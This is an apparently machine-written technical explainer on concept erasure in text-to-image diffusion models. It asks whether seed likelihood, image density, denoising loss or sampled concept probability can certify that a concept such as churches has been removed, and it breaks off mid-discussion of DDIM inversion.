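# Whether likelihood can certify that a concept has been removed from a generative model

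## What does it mean to remove a concept from a generative model, and to certify it?

Concept erasure is the editing of a trained generative model so that it stops producing one kind of content, called the concept, such as pictures of churches or paintings in the style of Van Gogh. It is most common with text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, and the output can include imitations of living artists and other material that people have good reason to object to. Developers can filter the collection and train the model again, but this takes a lot of computation. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, put the retraining of Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours. Editing the weights of a trained model can take minutes.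 The model is called the unedited model before the edit and the erased model after it.

The developer then has to show that the edit worked. Some researchers try to do this by measuring how probable the forbidden picture, or the random starting point behind it, still is under the edited model. Whether this likelihood could certify removal depends on what "removed" and "certify" mean, and authors use both words in quite different ways.

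### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

A diffusion model starts from noise and cleans it up, step by step, until a picture is left. To train one, developers take a real image, mix Gaussian noise into it (random values from a bell curve, one for every number in the image), and train a neural network to predict the noise from the mixture. In symbols,

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I),$$

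where $z_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ is a fixed schedule that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises. By the last step, $T$, hardly anything of the image remains. The network, with weights $\theta$, receives the mixture, the step number and an encoding $c$ of the caption. Training lowers its average squared error, $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2$.

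Stable Diffusion, the open model used in much erasure research, does all this on a compressed version of the image called the latent. An encoder makes the latent, and a decoder turns it back into pixels. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024), which has one of the best-known likelihood tests of erased models, uses version 1.4. In that version, the latent of a 512 by 512 colour image has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, while the image itself has 786,432.

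To make a new picture, the sampler draws 16,384 independent values from a standard Gaussian. Here, "seed" means this vector, not the integer that starts the random-number generator. The network predicts the noise in the vector, the sampler removes part of that noise, and the two steps repeat, 50 times in many experiments, until a clean latent is left for the decoder. Some samplers add fresh noise along the way, but a deterministic sampler adds none, so the seed, the prompt and the settings determine the picture.

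The prompt acts through cross-attention layers, which *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes as the link between text and image. Two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn each piece of the encoded prompt into a "key" and a "value". The network compares the keys with the visual features of the partly generated image to determine how much each word affects each part of the image, then mixes in the matching values.

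On its own this steers rather weakly, so samplers add classifier-free guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big].$$

With $w = 1$ this is the prediction with the prompt. With $w$ above 1, the picture moves further towards "church" than the network's own prediction would take it. The same weights therefore give different distributions of pictures at different guidance scales. Newer image models often use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy latent. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes erasure methods adapted to these models.

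### How developers edit a concept out

The most common approach is to redirect the effect of the prompt. *VisualErase* (2026) describes many existing methods in these terms: text about the target leads the erased model to some other concept. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced, does it with the guidance formula run backwards. A frozen copy of the unedited model, with weights $\theta^*$, supplies the training target, and the edit tunes the new weights until

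$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \approx \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\big],$$

where $c$ is now the name of the concept and $\eta$ is the strength of the push. Typing "Van Gogh" then moves the picture away from Van Gogh. No training images are needed, only the name.

ESD is derived from the goal of making each picture $x$ less likely the more strongly the unedited model associates it with the concept, $P_\theta(x) \propto P_{\theta^*}(x)/P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^\eta$. But the training rule adjusts the network's response to the prompt $c$, and how far the effect spreads beyond that prompt depends on which layers the developer tunes. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues tuned only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x), the model lost Van Gogh's style for prompts that mentioned him, and other artists' styles hardly changed.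 When they tuned the remaining layers (ESD-u), the edit also removed traces of Van Gogh from other painters' styles.

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the objective that many of these methods share as two squared differences. One pulls the erased model's prediction for the concept towards the unedited model's prediction for something harmless, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. The other keeps the erased model's prediction for neutral text close to the unedited model's. Both terms compare predictions for particular prompts, and neither directly measures which pictures the model can still make.

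Closed-form edits skip the training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, replaces only the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$. With $E$ the encoded names to erase, $c_i^*$ the harmless replacement for each name $c_i$, and $P$ the names to preserve, the new matrix $W$ minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^{*} \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2 .$$

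UCE computes new key and value matrices by solving a least-squares problem, which has an exact solution and takes under a minute. After the edit, an artist's name produces the same keys and values as a word such as "art". Image quality stayed close to the original with 100 artists erased at once but collapsed at 500. UCE is a very clear case of redirection because it leaves all other weights unchanged, including the layers that turn a noisy latent into brushstrokes.

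A third family of methods directly lowers the likelihood of the concept's images. The simplest is gradient ascent. To remove churches, for example, it shows the network pictures of churches and changes the weights to increase the prediction error on them, the reverse of normal training. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried a version of this, but it damaged neighbouring concepts, so they settled on a method that redirects the concept to another one (Van Gogh paintings become paintings).

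In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between removing a concept and preserving others. Averaged over the concepts they tested, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 0.6% of images generated from prompts naming it after gradient ascent, against 4.4% after UCE. For unrelated concepts, the classifier recognised 52.2% after gradient ascent and 75.0% after UCE. Lu and colleagues regard the methods as different in kind, with UCE steering the model around a concept and gradient ascent destroying its ability to generate it.

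### Three claims that "removed" can make

The weakest claim is that the model no longer produces the concept when asked for it by name, so that the prompt "a photo of a church" yields no church. The redirecting methods train for this. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) states the goal strictly, requiring undesired content to fall outside the support of the model's distribution under a target prompt, which is everything the model can produce from that prompt with nonzero probability. Taken literally, this is probably too much to ask, because a Gaussian gives every region some probability, and a sampler that adds Gaussian noise as it runs could in principle produce a church from any prompt. A usable claim has to be that the probability is negligible, with a number for how small it is.

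A stronger claim is that the model produces churches with negligible probability for every input in a stated class, including inputs that never name the concept. The claim must specify the class because, as *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) states in a formal proposition, erasure confined to a narrow set of prompts does not imply that the concept is gone from the model globally. The inputs also don't have to be text. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) observes that text-driven erasure works poorly against learned embeddings (prompt encodings that an optimiser finds, with no matching words) and against seeds found by inversion, the search for a seed from which a given model reproduces a given image.

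Seeds complicate the use of likelihood. If the class lets the user choose the seed and the sampler is deterministic, nothing in the process is random, and a given seed and prompt either produce a church or don't. "Negligible probability" has meaning only when something random remains, usually the seed. So the claim has to specify which inputs the user picks and which the sampler draws.

The most demanding claim is that nothing in the weights makes the concept easy to recover. Lu and colleagues describe ideal destruction as leaving a model that retains "no residual knowledge" of the concept and never generates it. In 2023, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues claimed that users could not circumvent their erasure method, ESD, even with access to the weights, but later researchers recovered erased concepts from ESD models. For language models, *SoK* (2025) distinguishes methods that try to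 remove knowledge from methods that only suppress its expression, and states that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

A model trained from scratch without the offending data can still produce the concept, so even retraining does not deliver everything people mean by "removed". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own photographs, some from Disney World, and the model still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse.

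"Easy to recover" also needs a comparison. Almost any image model can generate churches after further training on a few hundred photographs of them. This counts against the edit only if the edited model starts generating churches faster, or with less help, than a model known never to have had the concept (a negative control).

### Concept probability and certificates

To put a figure on "negligible", treat the concept as a set: let $A$ contain every picture that shows a church, from any angle and in any weather. The concept probability is the chance that the model, sampled in a stated way, lands in $A$:

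$$P(A) = \Pr_{c \sim \mathcal D,\; z_T \sim \mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\,G_\theta(z_T, c) \in A\,\big].$$

Here $G_\theta$ is the whole process from seed to pixels, including any noise the sampler adds, and $\mathcal D$ is the rule for choosing prompts. Changing the prompts, the guidance scale or the sampler changes $P(A)$.

A model can be likely to generate a church picture even if each individual church picture is extremely improbable. Similarly, any particular thirteen-card hand has a chance of about 1 in 635 billion, yet about 70% of hands contain at least one ace.

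Nobody can list the members of $A$, so in practice researchers use a classifier to define it, and the boundary is fuzzy. Bui and colleagues group "church" with "monastery", "bell cote", "dome" and "library" in their test set, and many real buildings fit two of those labels.

Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, estimated concept probabilities by sampling. For each erased model, Zhu generated 1,500 images from prompts for the concept with random seeds and used a classifier to measure how often the concept appeared. The classifier detected churches in 85.9% of images after UCE and 7.0% after RECE, a stronger closed-form method. The UCE rate is far above the 4.4% average that Lu and colleagues found, though the gap is less surprising given that Zhu computed a new UCE edit and the studies used different concepts and classifiers. Each rate applies only to the weights, prompts and classifier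 used to measure it, so you can infer little from the method's name alone.

A certificate is a stated bound on the concept probability, together with its error rate and the conditions under which it holds. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a formal version. They take the encoding of a prompt that names the concept and let it move a bounded distance in directions related to the concept. They then draw an encoding from a stated distribution over that region, draw the sampler's noise, and write $p^*$ for the chance that an ideal judge finds the concept in the resulting image. An exact upper limit on $p^*$ is out of reach, since it would take a perfect judge and a check of every point in a continuous region. So they ask for a bound $\hat B$, computed from a finite sample, such that

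$$\Pr\big(p^* \le \hat B + \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a margin of error and $\delta$ is the chance that the statement is false. The definition averages over the region. If 1% of the draws always gave a church and the rest never did, $p^*$ would be 1%, and a user who found that pocket would get a church every time. A certificate for every single input in the class is a stronger thing.

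"Certified" has an older use in machine unlearning, where, as Mansi and colleagues note, it refers to a bound on the statistical distance between an edited model's parameters and those of a model retrained without certain data. This is a guarantee about data, and CommonCanvas illustrates that it may imply little about outputs.

A certificate covers every input and seed in its scope, but a test can check only a small fraction of them. Random sampling partly closes this gap. If the concept appears at a true rate $p$, the chance that 1,500 images all come out clean is $(1-p)^{1500}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.002. So 1,500 clean images support the statement "at most 0.2%, with 95% confidence", which is the rule Zhu applies when the classifier finds nothing. This is a real certificate, but it holds only for those prompts and that classifier. A service that made a million images under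 the same conditions could still produce 2,000 churches.

A failed search gives no such number. Mansi and colleagues ran adversarial prompt searches against three models edited to drop a category of unsafe images, with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. They measured the recovery rate (also called attack success rate), which is the share of test images in which a classifier recognises the erased concept after a probe. At 100 queries it was 0% for all three models, so anyone who stopped there would have reported a clean result for each. At 10,000 it was 8% for ESD and 65% for UCE, with wide variation between runs, and the curves were still rising.

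Finding the concept is much more decisive. If the model generates even one church from an allowed input, and the tester did not supply the church through that input, this refutes the claim that no input in the class yields a church. For a claim about probability, it also matters how the church was found. If the true rate were one in a million, 1,500 random samples would contain a church only about 0.15% of the time, so finding one is strong evidence against a claimed rate that low. If an optimiser finds a church after 10,000 queries, this shows that the model can produce churches, but their probability under ordinary prompts could still be tiny.

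## Which quantities are called the likelihood of an image?

When researchers ask how likely a model is to make a church after that concept has been erased, they may mean any of four quantities. The seed likelihood scores the noise vector that an image starts from, and the image density scores the image itself. The denoising loss is used in place of the image density because it takes less compute. The concept probability is the chance that the model produces any church at all. Authors sometimes switch between these within one paper. Rusanovsky and colleagues count a concept as forgotten when the model can no longer produce images of it "with a reasonable likelihood", which is a claim about concept probability, but they measure the likelihood of seeds.

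### Seed likelihood

A seed $z$ is a list of $k$ independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so its density has a simple formula. The usual way to report it is as a negative log-likelihood (NLL), using natural logarithms:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\lVert z\rVert$ is the length of the vector, and a lower NLL means a more likely seed. Computing the NLL of a known seed takes one line of code. Getting a seed for a given image is harder because it requires inversion.

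The NLL formula contains no weights and no prompt, so a given vector has the same NLL under the unedited model and the erased model. An edit can change the NLL of a church photograph only by changing which vector the inversion returns. The NLL also depends only on the vector's length, so flipping the sign of every number in a seed leaves it the same but usually changes the picture.

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, $k$ is 16,384, so the constant term is 8,192 × 1.8379, or about 15,056. The other term is half the squared length of the seed. Each squared number averages 1, so this term averages 8,192, and the mean NLL of a random seed is about 23,248. Each halved square has a variance of one half, so the NLL has a variance of 8,192 and a standard deviation of about 90.5. The typical length of a seed is 128, the square root of 16,384, and about 99.7% of random seeds have a length between 125.9 and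 130.1.

Rusanovsky and colleagues tested what happens outside this range. They took one random vector, rescaled it to five different lengths, and generated a picture from each with the caption "cat". The formula gives these scores, which match the ones they print:

| Length of the seed | NLL | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,056 | 90.5 below |
| 100 | 20,056 | 35.3 below |
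| 128 | 23,248 | 0 |
| 150 | 26,306 | 33.8 above |
| 180 | 31,256 | 88.5 above |

The all-zero vector has the lowest possible NLL, yet it produced a poor image. Rusanovsky and colleagues explain that the model was trained on random Gaussian noise, which almost certainly never included the zero vector. They therefore compare an NLL with those of ordinary random seeds instead of treating it as an absolute score.

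### The typical set

The sampler never draws the most probable seed, just as a biased coin in practice never produces its most probable sequence. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you toss it 1,000 times, the single most probable sequence is all heads. It is about $10^{70}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But there are about $10^{290}$ sequences with 600 heads and only one with all heads, so in practice you always see close to 600 heads.

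The typical set is the region where almost all samples fall. In high dimensions, it can lie far from the point of highest density. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) gives the example of a 784-dimensional Gaussian, where the likelihood is highest at the origin but the vast majority of the probability lies in a shell of radius √784 = 28.

The shell comes from two opposing effects. At a distance $r$ from the origin, the density is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, which falls as $r$ grows, and the amount of space is proportional to $r^{k-1}$, which rises. Their product peaks at $r = \sqrt{k-1}$, which is almost exactly 128 for $k = 16{,}384$ dimensions. The density at the origin is about $10^{3558}$ times as high as at a typical seed, yet the chance that a random seed falls within a distance of 100 from the origin is below 1 in $10^{370}$.

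A low NLL is therefore poor evidence that a seed is ordinary. If an inversion returned a church seed with an NLL of 20,000, its likelihood would be far higher than a typical random seed's, but random sampling would never produce a vector that short. The best evidence that a seed looks ordinary is an NLL within a few hundred of 23,248.

### Image density

The image density is the density at the image's seed, corrected for how much the sampler stretched or squeezed space in turning the seed into the image. If a map stretches a line to twice its length, the same probability covers twice the distance, so the density halves. If the map squeezes the line, the density rises.

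This needs a deterministic sampler, and Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, supplied the equation for one. They showed that every diffusion process, random as it is, has a deterministic counterpart with the same distribution of noisy images at every moment. They named it the probability flow ODE (ordinary differential equation). With the kind of noise schedule that Stable Diffusion uses, it is

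$$\frac{dz_t}{dt} = v_\theta(z_t, t) = -\frac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left[z_t - \frac{\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\right],$$

where $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the schedule adds noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction. If you follow the equation from $t=0$ to $t=T$, a clean latent turns into a seed. If you follow it in the other direction, the seed turns back into the latent. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes DDIM, a widely used deterministic sampler, as the standard sampler based on this equation.

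The stretching correction comes from a theorem in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018). When an equation like this carries a point along, the log density at the point changes at a rate equal to minus the divergence of $v_\theta$. The divergence is the rate at which a small cloud of points around it expands. Song and colleagues add up these changes along the whole path:

$$\log p_\theta(z_0 \mid c) = \underbrace{\log \mathcal N(z_T; 0, I)}_{\text{seed term}} + \underbrace{\int_0^T \nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(z_t,t)\,dt}_{\text{volume term}} .$$

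The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an image equals the NLL of its seed plus the logarithm of the factor by which generation expands a small volume around that seed. This second term depends on the model's weights all along the path from seed to image.

To compute the density, you solve the equation from the clean latent to the noise in small steps, record the divergence at each step, and apply the Gaussian formula at the end. An exact divergence requires one derivative for each of the 16,384 coordinates. Song and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the matrix of derivatives by a random vector on both sides, which gives the correct divergence on average. This takes about as much computation as running the network once more, and *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) gives the saving as a factor of about $D$, the number of dimensions.

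Researchers often divide the NLL by $D \log 2$ and report it in bits per dimension, so that results for images of different sizes can be compared. Song and colleagues reached 2.99 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. This was a record for their method of measurement.

The formula for this likelihood is exact, as Song and colleagues say, but computed values are approximate because the solver takes finite steps and the divergence is an estimate, as *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* points out. The values also describe the model's learned distribution, which only approximates the true distribution of images. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026), which uses the same formula to estimate densities for rare weather, notes this difference between the learned and true distributions. The difference is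 a problem for a climate scientist but an advantage for someone auditing an erased model, who wants to know what the model does.

Auditors have to be careful about which variable a density describes. In latent diffusion, both the equation and the density calculation run on the compressed latent. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) computes its densities this way. Stable Diffusion's latent has far fewer numbers than the picture, so its pictures fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values and have no ordinary density over pixels. The so-called density of an image from such a model is the density of its latent.

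The density also depends on the prompt, guidance scale and sampler. *CACFG* (2026) notes that sampling with classifier-free guidance no longer corresponds to a true diffusion process. You can compute a density for a guided deterministic sampler by using the guided prediction as $v_\theta$, but this density describes only that sampler, and a random sampler is no longer guaranteed to give the same distribution.

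Even without guidance, a single network has two densities. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) defines one for the sampler that adds noise as it runs and another for the deterministic sampler. The two densities agree if the network's predictions are perfect. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) notes that only the deterministic sampler's density can be calculated exactly at a given image.

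Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, introduced a way to estimate the density for the noisy sampler and tested it on two CIFAR-10 models. Over 512 samples from each model, the estimates correlated with the deterministic sampler's densities at 0.996 and 0.999. This suggests that the difference matters little for newly trained models. It's less clear for an erased model, because an edit such as ESD trains the network towards a target that need not match any diffusion process, so the two densities need not stay close.

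An image with high density isn't necessarily realistic, either. When Karczewski and colleagues steered the sampler towards the densest regions, they got cartoon-like drawings and blurry images, from models whose training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a picture raised its likelihood. On one set of face photographs, the likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image. Part of the density difference between church and parachute photographs may therefore come from the detailed brickwork of churches and the plain sky around parachutes.

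Shortening a seed raises its likelihood and usually also raises the density of the picture, which keeps its content but loses detail. In *Devil is in the Details*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) found that a small step towards a shorter seed would raise the picture's density for 97% of seeds in a CIFAR-10 model and 100% in EDM2, a larger latent model. They also constructed a case where it fails. This result doesn't tell you which of two different pictures has the higher density, and for ordinary samples the seed term is little help with that. The NLLs of random seeds differ by a few hundred at most, so any larger gap between two ordinary pictures has to come from the volume term.

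### The denoising loss as a stand-in

Solving the equation takes many runs of the network for every image. The denoising loss, the squared error that training reduces, is easier to get, and with the right weighting of noise levels it gives a bound on the density. *Anchoring VAE Fine-Tuning to Its Latent Diffusion Prior* (2026) uses the form

$$R(z_0) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\lambda_{\min}}^{\lambda_{\max}} \mathbb E_{\epsilon}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_\lambda, \lambda) - \epsilon \big\rVert^2 \, d\lambda ,$$

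where $\lambda = \log\big(\alpha/(1-\alpha)\big)$ measures how much image is left relative to the noise. Up to two terms for the ends of the range, $R$ is an upper bound on the NLL of the image. This is the variational bound, and papers often give it with the opposite sign as the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

How loose is the bound? In their 2024 paper, Karczewski and colleagues give the gap as

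$$\log p^{\text{SDE}}(z_0) - \mathrm{ELBO}(z_0) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^T \mathbb E\Big[ g(t)^2 \big\lVert s_\theta(z_t,t) - \nabla\log p^{\text{SDE}}_t(z_t)\big\rVert^2\Big] dt .$$

Here $p^{\text{SDE}}$ is the density for the sampler that adds noise, and $g(t)$ sets how much noise enters at each moment. The term $s_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction rescaled into an estimate of the score, the direction in which the density rises fastest. The gap measures how far this estimate is from the true score of the images that the model's own sampler produces. It can't be negative, and we can't compute it directly because the true score is unknown.

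A low loss on a church picture shows that the density there is at least a certain value, but a high loss can mean either that the density is low or that the gap is wide. Gradient ascent on pictures of the concept therefore raises the upper bound on their NLL without necessarily raising the NLL itself.

The weighting can also hide changes in the features that a concept depends on. *Anchoring VAE Fine-Tuning to Its Latent Diffusion Prior* measured $R$ for latents from several versions of an image encoder, on 64 frames. Two fine-tuned versions scored 0.71 and 0.69, on a scale where ordinary colour frames score 1.00 and pure noise scores 2.77. But at one very noisy level ($\lambda = -4.25$), the network's error was about 11 times smaller for one version than for the other. The totals were still close because the two least noisy levels made up more than 80% of them. Those levels mostly concern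 fine texture, while the noisy ones probably do more to determine whether a building has a steeple. An edit could therefore disrupt the large shapes of churches and barely change $R$.

### Concept probability

The previous three quantities are each about one seed or one picture, while the concept probability covers the whole set $A$. For a given prompt $c$ and a deterministic sampler $G_\theta$, two integrals give the same value:

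$$P(A \mid c) = \int_A p_\theta(x \mid c)\,dx = \int \mathbf 1\big[G_\theta(z,c)\in A\big]\;\mathcal N(z;0,I)\,dz ,$$

where $x$ stands for the model's output and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first integral adds up image density over all churches. The second adds up seed density over the preimage of the concept, all the seeds that yield a church. They are equal because generation moves probability around without creating or destroying any.

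Nobody can compute the first integral, because it requires the density at every possible church image, but the second is easy to estimate by counting the random samples that show churches, without computing any densities.

Researchers who study rare outputs use the same definition. *iADD* (2026) defines rarity as the probability that a text-to-image model, given a prompt, generates an image in the set $A$ of images that score above a threshold on some measure. The measure can be a concept classifier's score, and changing the threshold then changes both $A$ and its probability.

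Counting takes many images when the concept is rare. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the relative variance of the estimate of a probability $P$ as $(1-P)/(NP)$ for $N$ sampled images. Measuring a probability of 1 in 500 to within about 10% takes around 50,000 images, and measuring one in a million takes around 100 million. Showing only that a probability is below some limit takes fewer images.

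Image density could replace this counting if an edit lowered the density throughout $A$. If the density at every church picture fell by at least a factor of a million, the concept probability would also fall by at least that factor. But a developer can check only a sample of pictures, and these might be the same photographs used for the edit.

Precision is also a problem. A millionfold drop in density adds only ln(10⁶) ≈ 13.8 to the NLL. Spread over 16,384 dimensions, that is 0.0012 bits per dimension, too small to show in a figure given to two decimals, such as 2.99. A model that makes a church in every picture and one that makes a church once in a million pictures could therefore have the same reported figure. The increase of 13.8 is also much smaller than the ordinary spread of 90.5 in the NLL of random seeds.

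### A likely seed for an output the model almost never makes

A small example shows how much seed likelihood and image density can differ. Suppose each "image" is a single number $x$, and the model's outputs follow an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −5 and 5, each with variance 1. The seed $z$ is also a single number, drawn from a standard Gaussian.

Paths of the deterministic equation never cross, so in one dimension they keep the seeds in order. Only one order-preserving map turns the single Gaussian into the two peaks. It matches each seed to the output that has the same share of probability to its left:

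$$\Phi(z) = \tfrac12\Phi(x+5) + \tfrac12\Phi(x-5),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The output $x=0$ has half the probability on either side, so its seed is $z=0$, the likeliest seed there is. But $x=0$ lies in the valley between the peaks, where the density is about 1.5 in a million.

| Output $x$ | Seed $z$ | Seed NLL | Image density | Image NLL |
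|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the valley) | 0 | 0.92 | 0.0000015 | 13.42 |
| 5 (a peak) | 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.199 | 1.61 |
| 7 (the outer slope of a peak) | 2.28 | 3.51 | 0.027 | 3.61 |

The valley has the highest seed likelihood and the outer slope the lowest, but the valley has by far the lowest image density, about 1/18,000 of the density at 7. The rankings differ because of the volume term. Around $z=0$ the map stretches the line by a factor of $e^{12.5}$, about 268,000, and the exponent 12.5 equals the gap between the two NLLs in the valley's row.

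Now suppose the concept is the interval from −1 to 1. Its probability is about 3 in 100,000, so you would expect one such output in around 32,000 samples. Its preimage is the set of seeds within 0.00004 of zero. Inverting any output in that interval would give a seed with a nearly perfect score, so you might conclude that the model makes the concept easily.

Real image models also have stretched regions. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) explains them by the same argument. Generation preserves probability, so a region of seeds has to spread out when it ends up where the model's density is low. In a two-dimensional example with several Gaussian peaks, a small patch of seeds near the middle grew into a much larger region. The paper also found that in Stable Diffusion 3.5, reconstructions after inversion had larger errors where the stretching was stronger.

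Checking that the seed is typical doesn't solve the problem. Extend the example to 16,384 dimensions by adding 16,383 coordinates that are independent of the first and that the model leaves as ordinary Gaussian noise. The concept is still a first coordinate between −1 and 1, and its probability is still 3 in 100,000. A seed that produces it has a first number very close to zero and 16,383 ordinary ones. The NLL of such a seed averages about 23,247.4, against 23,247.9 for a random seed. The standard deviation is 90.5, so nobody could tell the two apart by their NLL.

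## Why does one image have more than one seed?

In the one-number example above, every output came from exactly one seed, because the exact equation keeps the seeds in order. Auditors of erased models instead run a sampler with about 50 steps, a prompt, a guidance scale and a decoder, and they usually start from a photograph that the model never made. One picture can then have a great many seeds, and their NLLs can differ. An auditor who inverts a church photograph gets one of these seeds, and which one depends partly on the search method.

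### Running the sampler backwards

DDIM, the deterministic sampler in most of these tests, moves from a noisy latent $z_t$ to a slightly cleaner one, $z_{t-1}$. It uses the network's noise prediction to guess the clean latent, then mixes that guess with the same predicted noise at the next, lower noise level. Written as a single step, this is

$$z_{t-1} = m_t z_t + n_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c), \qquad m_t = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}/\alpha_t}, \qquad n_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}} - m_t\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}.$$

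The noise schedule fixes the numbers $m_t$ and $n_t$. Inversion goes the other way, so it has to solve for $z_t$:

$$z_t = \frac{z_{t-1} - n_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{m_t}.$$

The unknown $z_t$ is on both sides. To predict the noise, the network needs the noisier latent as its input, and that latent is the thing we are looking for. Standard DDIM inversion gets around this by using the latent it already has, on the assumption that

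$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \approx \epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t,c).$$

Each step then needs only one noise prediction, and the process runs from the clean latent to a seed. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) justifies the reversal by treating the update as an Euler step, a short straight-line move along the path of a differential equation. With enough steps, neighbouring latents are so close that the substitution causes little error.

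With fewer steps the error matters, and it builds up along the path. *Lightning-Fast Image Inversion and Editing for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Samuel, Meiri and colleagues, 2023) explains that the error depends on the gap between the two latents and on how sensitive the network is to its input. It is therefore worst in models that generate a picture in two to four steps. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) reports large errors in the first inversion steps, next to the clean image, even with 1,000 steps.

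Exact inversion has to find a latent $\hat z_t$ that comes out unchanged when you put it into the right-hand side:

$$\hat z_t = h(\hat z_t), \qquad h(\xi) = \frac{z_{t-1} - n_t\,\epsilon_\theta(\xi,t,c)}{m_t}.$$

Such a point is a fixed point of $h$. The obvious way to find one is to start with a guess and apply $h$ repeatedly. Suppose the network's prediction changes by at most $L$ when its input moves by 1. Then each application of $h$ multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most $L\,|n_t|/m_t$. If that factor is below 1, there is exactly one fixed point and the guesses converge to it. If it is above 1, there may be several, and the guesses may not converge.

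*ReNoise* (2024) uses iterative renoising, which feeds each new estimate of $z_t$ back into the network and takes a weighted average of the estimates as the next point on the path. *Noise Map Guidance* (2024) describes null-text optimisation, which keeps the path from standard inversion and tunes the encoding of the empty prompt at every step until guided generation retraces that path.

Null-text optimisation complicates any use of seed likelihood because the NLL scores only the seed, while reproducing the image also requires the tuned encodings. The seed has 16,384 numbers, and Samuel and colleagues note that the encodings add up to nearly 3 million per image for a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion.

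### When an image has exactly one seed

If the network's prediction varies smoothly with its input, exactly one path of the probability flow ODE passes through each point. So if you fix the network, prompt and guidance scale, start from the exact latent, and solve the equation exactly, you get only one seed. The density formula in the previous section relies on this one-to-one mapping. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* includes it in the definition of a flow, which must be invertible and differentiable in both directions.

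An audit of a real erased model usually breaks several of these conditions at once.

The auditor has an image, but the path to a seed starts from a latent. The decoder can turn different latents into nearly the same image, and each latent has its own seed. A photograph probably has no exact seed, because a camera image almost certainly lies a little off the thin surface of images that the decoder can produce. It has seeds only if the auditor accepts an approximate match.

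**Changing the prompt or the guidance scale** changes the function that turns seeds into images, so the same latent gets a different seed. An image can have one seed under the caption "a church", another under an empty prompt, and a third under "a church" with stronger guidance. Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* that people who edit images often invert with a lower guidance scale than they generate with.

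Strong guidance makes inversion unstable. At a scale of 7, the guided prediction is 7 times the prediction with the prompt minus 6 times the prediction without it. In the worst case, it changes 13 times as fast as either one, and the factor that has to stay below 1 grows in proportion.

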